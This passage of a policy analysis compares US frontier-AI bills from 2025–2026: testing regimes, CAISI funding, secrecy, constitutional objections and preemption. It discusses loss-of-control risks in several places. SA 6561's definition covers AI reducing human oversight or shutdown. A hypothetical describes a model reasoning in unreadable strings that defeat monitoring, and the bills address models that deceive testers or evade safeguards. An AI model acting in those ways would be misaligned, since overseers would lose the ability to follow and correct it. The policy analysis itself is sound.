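The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one to Anthropic would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary could describe a similar letter as ordinary export control.

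The June jailbreak probably would not have met the bill's high standard, since Anthropic said it exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic's other main argument, that older models could do the same things, might be of limited help, because the bill excludes information only if it is publicly available from a source that isn't another general-purpose AI model.

### Two bills that are easier to pass

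Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026. According to an Axios description that Lau and colleagues quote, it would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, alongside the voluntary incident-reporting system. The description mentions neither a penalty nor a power to block a release, so it is safer to read the bill as a way to organize testing than as a licensing system. The Senate has taken no reported action on it since.

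The House Science Committee's bill would require the least of developers. It would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but it describes no new penalty for models that do poorly in testing. The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It is the only one of the five proposals that a committee is known to have approved.

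Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, but they would give the government's AI work to different officials. According to the Washington Examiner, the first draft of the FRONTIER Act would have required companies to report accidents to CAISI, which would also have licensed the assessors. The version Obernolte introduced gives those jobs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. If Congress passed both bills, it would need to settle how the two offices would work together.

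### Secret test results

Government testers have good reasons to keep some results and test questions secret. A detailed report on how a model helped build a weapon could help someone build one. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train its model to do well on them without making it safer.

But secrecy also makes a test less useful. Under the June 2 order, a classified process sets the threshold for a covered model, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify and has to ask. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". An engineer without a security clearance might therefore learn that a model failed but not how, which would make it harder to fix. Many of the best AI engineers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance.

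The public has even less information. Outsiders could see that testing had delayed GPT-5.6's release, but not whether the testing had found anything. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of "verifiable evidence".

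Congress could require testers to publish the type of danger, the general method and the overall result, and to classify only the details. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. Developers would publish redacted assessments and explain what they removed, and Commerce would publish its final emergency orders. Officials could also share the full findings with a few employees at each company who have security clearances.

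### Whether the testers could keep up

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The House Science bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. CAISI's proposed budget would be about 0.6 percent of that annual amount. If six developers each released four major models or updates a year, the center would have about $830,000 for each one, and that money would also have to pay for its research, offices and all its other work.

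CAISI has problems besides money. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). If that arrangement continued, a developer on bad terms with the president could reasonably doubt that it would get a fair test, and the public could worry that a developer the president liked would be tested too leniently.

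OpenAI itself has called for a stronger CAISI in a June proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates. The company would benefit from its plan, which would also override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid the capacity problem by using private assessors, which could hire staff faster than an agency and pay them more. But the developers would choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor that wanted repeat business might go easy on its client. To limit this risk, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and lets Commerce revoke licenses. It also protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might persuade more firms to take on the work but also removes a strong reason to do it carefully.

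In July the administration was weighing a third arrangement, an independent watchdog modeled on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite. FINRA is the body through which the brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision.

### Constitutional objections

Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which easily includes frontier models. Objections based on developers' individual rights are harder to answer, and most depend on how Congress writes the law.

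**Free speech.** Some courts have treated computer code as speech. If releasing a model is also speech, requiring a license first could be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required any such system to provide quick review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act might not meet that standard. Its first-stage orders could last 45 days, and during that time a court could review one only if the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional.

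The government would reply that it was regulating what a model does, such as finding a way into a hospital's network, not the ideas it expresses. Courts have accepted similar arguments about software that breaks copy protection. The argument is strong for hacking tools but weaker for a model's written answers about chemistry.

Companies can also object to reporting requirements as compelled speech. Courts generally allow the government to make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, and a score on a standard test probably qualifies. A company would have a better case against a rule that made it publish an opinion on a disputed question, such as how likely its model is to cause a disaster.

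A demand for a model's weights could count as a search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department ask for weights and training data. Congress could reduce the legal risk by giving developers a similar chance to object.

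**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret test data can be property. It also held that the government could use data a company submitted for pesticide approval, as long as the company knew the terms in advance. If the government broke a promise of confidentiality, it might owe compensation. The main legal risk for a testing law therefore comes from what officials do with a model after testing it, and strict limits on copying and sharing would greatly reduce that risk.

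None of these objections rules out compulsory testing in general. Makers of drugs and pesticides must already submit test data before they can sell their products. But lawsuits could delay a new law for years, and courts have not yet decided how much of what an AI model produces counts as speech. Voluntary testing largely avoids these objections, as long as the company freely consents.

### What could go into a defense or intelligence bill

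The parts of a testing system that build up the government's own abilities fit these bills well. Those that bind every developer do not.

| Part of a testing system | How well it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Classified test facilities | Very well | The armed services and intelligence committees already oversee secure government laboratories |
| More work for the NSA's AI Security Center | Very well | Congress has used these bills for the center before |
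| A legal basis and higher funding limit for CAISI | Fairly well | The House committee responsible has already approved a bill |
| Tests of models that the Pentagon buys | Very well | The government can set terms as a customer |
| A duty on every developer to submit its models | Poorly | The commerce committees' leaders would have to agree |
| A power to block a release | Very poorly | It would also face White House opposition and raise harder constitutional questions |

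The Energy Department is the most natural place for classified tests. Its nuclear weapons laboratories have secure computers and people who know which information would help someone build a bomb. The annual NDAA already authorizes the department's weapons programs, so the armed services committees could add a testing facility there without entering another committee's jurisdiction. Developers would still choose whether to submit their models.

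The AI Security Center is an example of how one part of a larger bill can become law. The NSA created the center in 2023 to help protect AI systems from attack and theft. In 2024 Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed writing it into law as part of a wider bill on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That year's intelligence authorization included the center and became law as part of the FY2025 NDAA, but Warner was still trying to pass an incident-reporting system in 2026.

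Under the June 2 order, the NSA's director already decides which models are covered, so Congress could write that role into an intelligence bill and have the center do the testing. The NSA has the necessary hacking experts and classified systems. But it also spies on foreign networks, and a developer's customers abroad might not like the agency having access to unreleased models. Congress could address part of that worry by barring the NSA from using what it learns from the tests for its own hacking.

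Among the civilian measures, the CAISI bill has the best chance because its committee has finished its work, as the House committees had on the export-control and investment laws before the 2018 negotiation. The bill still needs agreement from the Senate Commerce Committee. A defense authorization does not itself provide money, so a higher funding limit would not pay for any tests until the appropriations committees acted.

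The Defense Production Act offers one other possible way to require developers to report test results. Congress used the FY2026 NDAA to extend the act, which is the responsibility of the banking committees, not the commerce committees. When Congress next extends it, sponsors could try to add a version of Biden's reporting requirement. Because that version would be law, a new president could not revoke it by executive order. The commerce committees would probably object that the amendment was really about AI. Even if it passed, it would require only reports, and a developer could still refuse to let the government test its model.

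## What a national-security framing covers and leaves out

A law that required testing would still have to specify which dangers to test for. Critics of putting safety rules in defense and intelligence bills expect a rule written as a security measure to lose much of its substance, because it might cover fewer hazards, protect fewer people, or give outsiders fewer ways to check on the companies. The bills from 2025 and 2026 support the concern about outside checks much more than the concern about hazards.

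### The hazards each bill names

The table compares four bills. Two are security measures: the Schiff–Banks antitrust amendment (SA 6561) and the Banks–Gillibrand contractor bill. The FRONTIER Act is the main civilian bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, mixes the two approaches. It went to the Commerce Committee but would have the Energy Department run classified tests. The entries for the contractor bill follow Vincent's account, and the others follow the bills' own texts.

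| Hazard | SA 6561 | Banks–Gillibrand bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Not listed | As "weaponization" by an adversary | Yes, if catastrophic |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Attacks on the contractor's own models and data | As a threat to critical infrastructure | Yes, if catastrophic |
| Model theft | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
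| Loss of human control | Yes | Evading safeguards, acting without a prompt | Yes, in seven forms | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes, if it could lead to certain other dangers | Not listed | As a subject for study | Not in its risk definitions |
| Discrimination | No | Not listed | Possibly, as harm to civil liberties | No |
| Consumer harm | No | Not listed | Not listed | Only if catastrophic |
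| Job loss | No | Not listed | As harm to "healthy labor markets" | No |

The last three rows weaken the critics' case, because the main civilian bill, the FRONTIER Act, does little better on them than the security bills. Under its U.S. House text, a risk is catastrophic only above 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent defrauded 10,000 retirees of $5,000 each, the loss would be $50 million, or 5 percent of the damage threshold. A biased hiring tool would probably never meet either threshold, no matter how many applicants it rejected.

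The bill leaves out these hazards because it concentrates on catastrophes, a choice a civilian sponsor can make as easily as a defense committee can. Critics made the same complaint about the FRONTIER Act's first draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its attention to loss of control but said existing state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

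Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions jobs. It lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as one kind of incident. Because the list uses "and", an official could argue that an incident must erode all three to count.

Some security texts are much narrower than the two in the table. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency issue guidance against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Representative Ronny Jackson's amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee, covers insider threats, espionage and other risks from personnel. A developer could fully follow both sets of guidance and still train a model that deceives its testers.

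### Loss of control in SA 6561

SA 6561 is the strongest evidence that a security measure can cover a wide range of hazards. As printed in the Congressional Record, it defines a security risk as the potential for AI to do any of six things:

1. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
2. Disrupt critical infrastructure in a way likely to have a significant effect on security, the economy or public health
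3. Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control, contain or shut down the AI
4. Improve AI autonomously, or help it do so, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of one of the first three
5. Fall into the hands of a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or be developed by one, in a way that significantly threatens national security
6. Be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four or benefits a covered nation

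Only the fifth always involves a foreign government. The definition also applies during development, training and testing, so it includes models that are never released.

The third item is especially broad because it does not require the AI to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains a model that reasons in strings of numbers that the developer's monitoring software cannot read. The developer can no longer follow what the model is doing, even though the model is not hiding anything on purpose. SA 6561 would probably treat this as a security risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report an incident only if the developer lost control of the model, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

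The sponsors did not need a public incident to persuade them to include these risks. Latta's House version, dated June 18, 2026, already had essentially the same definition before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Its title, "Collaboration on frontier model risks", does not mention adversaries.

The sponsors' publicity was much narrower than the bill's text. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which announced the stand-alone version, presented it as a way to combat Chinese espionage "and other serious national security threats". A senator who supported the bill because of China would also be voting for a definition that includes an American model escaping its American developer's control.

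Loss of control is also becoming a normal subject for security specialists. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts, partly about how likely they think loss of control is. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the work.

### Why a permission can be so broad

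SA 6561 is probably broad in large part because it would give companies a legal protection and require nothing of them. Developers have reason to welcome broad wording in a permission, since each added hazard is another subject on which they may cooperate. They have reason to fight the same wording in a duty, where each added hazard is another danger to monitor and another way to be fined.

Vague wording also causes fewer problems in a permission than in a requirement. The definition depends on an AI's potential to do harm, and many frontier models could give substantial help with a cyberattack. If Congress used the same definition in a law that required developers to report every security risk, cautious developers would report almost every model they trained, while less cautious ones would guess which risks counted. Congress would need to add a clearer threshold, which could easily make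 the definition narrower.

A broad definition also has a drawback in a provision that grants a permission. The more risks the definition includes, the more kinds of cooperation among competitors it protects from antitrust law. That could mean higher prices or slower releases for customers.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill combines a broad definition with a duty, but the Senate has not voted on it. The two texts on developers' own safety practices that got furthest in the FY2027 defense process were SA 6561, which grants a permission, and Jackson's amendment, which offers voluntary guidance. This is consistent with a trade-off between breadth and obligation, but two cases are too few to establish one.

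For automated AI research, SA 6561 would let two developers share information about a model that was improving itself, but would not require either to tell the government. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal is narrower than SA 6561 but would give officials information they might not otherwise get.

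### Whom the bills protect

The contractor bill has the narrowest purpose of the four because it ties its reporting rules to the Defense Department's security. A flaw that endangered hospital patients would fall under those rules only if it also threatened the department. SA 6561 protects a wider group because its second item includes national public health and safety.

The FRONTIER Act protects people in general, but it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If a federal agency lawfully used a model that wrongly marked thousands of people as security threats, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under the act, however severe the consequences for those people.

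Defense bills are better suited to covering some of those government uses. Vincent cites research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend to favor rapid escalation and preemptive strikes under time pressure. A mistaken escalation could kill far more than 50 people, but the civilian bill would not cover it if the military's use of the model was lawful. The armed services committees could write a rule on such military uses without asking another committee.

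### Who can check the companies

The bills differ most in how much they let people outside the company and the government learn and do.

| Means of accountability | SA 6561 | Banks–Gillibrand bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | A secret notice to the Attorney General before a joint delay | To the Pentagon | To the developer and Congress | Public safety plans, model reports and audit summaries |
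| Independent audits | None | Not listed | Classified, where feasible | Every year for large developers |
| Courts | Antitrust suits over conduct outside the exemption | Contract and fraud cases | Fines for refusing to take part | Suits by the US attorney general and participating states |
| A way for insiders to report | None | Not listed | None | A confidential channel open to the public |

The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from making its auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. If the auditor found that the developer had ignored its own safety plan, the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Customers, journalists and rival researchers could then ask about the problem. If a contractor reported the same failure under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the Pentagon would learn about it, but the public might not.

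The civilian bill also allows some secrecy. Developers could redact parts of their reports, and they could delay publishing a report on a model released only to customers bound by confidentiality for security reasons. Starting by January 2028, Congress would receive anonymized totals of the incidents that Commerce had reviewed.

The security bills give whistleblowers the least protection. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have extended state anti-retaliation laws nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). But the incident-reporting program in the House's defense bill would ban retaliation only by the Pentagon.

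A rule on a narrow subject can still provide strong public accountability. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents. Their bill covers only hacking, but it could bring evidence about those incidents into open court.

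Security bills could make more information public than they do. For example, Congress could require the Pentagon to publish a yearly summary of contractors' reports without naming the companies. The FY2026 act already requires something similar for the AI Futures Steering Committee's report.

### Securitization and executive power

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. In the classic version of the theory, a political leader presents something as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, it becomes more willing to accept urgent measures that bypass normal politics. The threat need not be real, as long as enough people believe in it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies this theory to the United States.

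A study of 25 documents and statements from US government bodies, technical groups and the press found two main ways of talking about AI and security. Threat language names an enemy and justifies exceptional action, including secrecy. Risk language describes dangers with many causes and favors prevention through ordinary regulation.

Two official documents show the contrast. A 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had a very different emphasis:

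| Share of the passages the authors coded | 2019 commission report | 2023 Biden order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

SA 6561 mixes the two styles. Its first four items mostly describe risks that don't involve a particular enemy, while the fifth and much of the sixth are about hostile countries.

The main concern is that governments can use security language to expand their power. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* links closer ties between AI and security institutions to coordination by the executive branch, classified evaluations and less transparency. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points to weaknesses in national security law, including broad grants of power from Congress, weak oversight by courts and few requirements for officials to give reasons. It discusses AI tools that security agencies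 use, but the same weaknesses could affect how those agencies regulate developers.

Some events in 2026 fit this concern. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not say who had seen its framework for testing models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the administration to publish it, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A small developer that has never seen the rules cannot prepare for them as well as a large one that has. The June order against Anthropic, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* discusses, also relied on a security power and came without a public technical finding.

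These examples do not prove that the security label caused the secrecy, since the administration might have handled a civilian program the same way. The 2025 study can't settle the question either, because it analyzes how officials and experts talk, not how laws work in practice.

Civilian bills can also give the executive branch a lot of power. The House "kill switch" bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act would allow similar emergency orders, but with written findings and time limits. Those safeguards probably matter more than whether Congress calls the bill a security measure.

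Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also see possible benefits in a security approach. If the United States made developers protect model weights from China, the same protection could keep them from terrorists. The authors compare this to biological weapons, where states first ended their own programs for national reasons and later negotiated a treaty. They expect worse results when a government's main goal is to beat a rival, because it may then militarize the technology and take less care.

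They also argue that some AI rules need no national-security justification. Drug and aviation companies routinely report test results to regulators, and AI developers could do the same. Supporters of using defense bills could agree but point out that Congress has not passed such a rule for AI through ordinary legislation.

### Whether other laws can fill the gaps

Supporters can reply that frontier safety is a narrow subject and that no bill needs to address every harm from AI. Aircraft safety rules do not ban discrimination against passengers, because other laws do. Similarly, employment law already applies when a company uses AI to choose among job applicants, and fraud is illegal whether or not a scammer uses a chatbot.

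This is a good answer to the complaint about missing hazards if the other laws exist. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) groups bills on civil liberties and consumer protection together and lists employment bills separately. In August its list of enacted laws had one entry, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Congress can pass a narrow AI consumer protection as a standalone bill, but it has rarely done so. Job loss is the hazard that other laws cover least, since existing law does little to stop an employer from replacing workers with software.

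The reply does not address the weaker outside checks, because a consumer law will not make public what a developer reported to the Pentagon about its model.

### What narrow first laws lead to

A narrow law could help a broader one pass by giving later lawmakers definitions and experience to use. It could also prevent a broader law by letting Congress say it has dealt with the problem. Both have happened in American history.

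| First step | What followed |
|---|---|
| A 1906 law against mislabeled and adulterated food and drugs | In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe |
| Separate privacy laws for credit reports (1970), video rentals (1988), health records (1996) and children online (1998) | Twenty-five years after the last of these, Congress had still passed no general privacy law |
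| The 2015 law permitting companies to share information on cyberattacks | In 2022 Congress ordered mandatory incident reporting for critical infrastructure |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | In 2026 House members drafted a federal bill with similar requirements |

The 2015 law is the closest match to SA 6561 because it also gave companies a permission. It did not prevent Congress from adding a duty seven years later, but that was after the pipeline attack. The 1938 drug law also followed a disaster. In both cases, the crisis may have done more than the earlier law to bring about the stronger one.

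The state AI laws have spread without covering many more hazards. The federal draft largely copied their definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One state's definition and its omissions can therefore become the starting point for national rules.

The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. Preemption is the most direct way for a narrow law to displace broader ones, because states lose the power to go further.

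The evidence slightly favors the view that narrow laws leave room for broader ones, but it is weak. It comes from a few well-known cases that aren't a representative sample, and nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the first law. The privacy example is also hard to interpret because disagreements about preemption and lawsuits might have blocked a general law anyway.

The risk from a preemption clause is much clearer because the clause appears in a bill's text. Neither SA 6561 nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a clause blocking state AI safety laws, so California could still pass a stricter safety law if Congress enacted either one.
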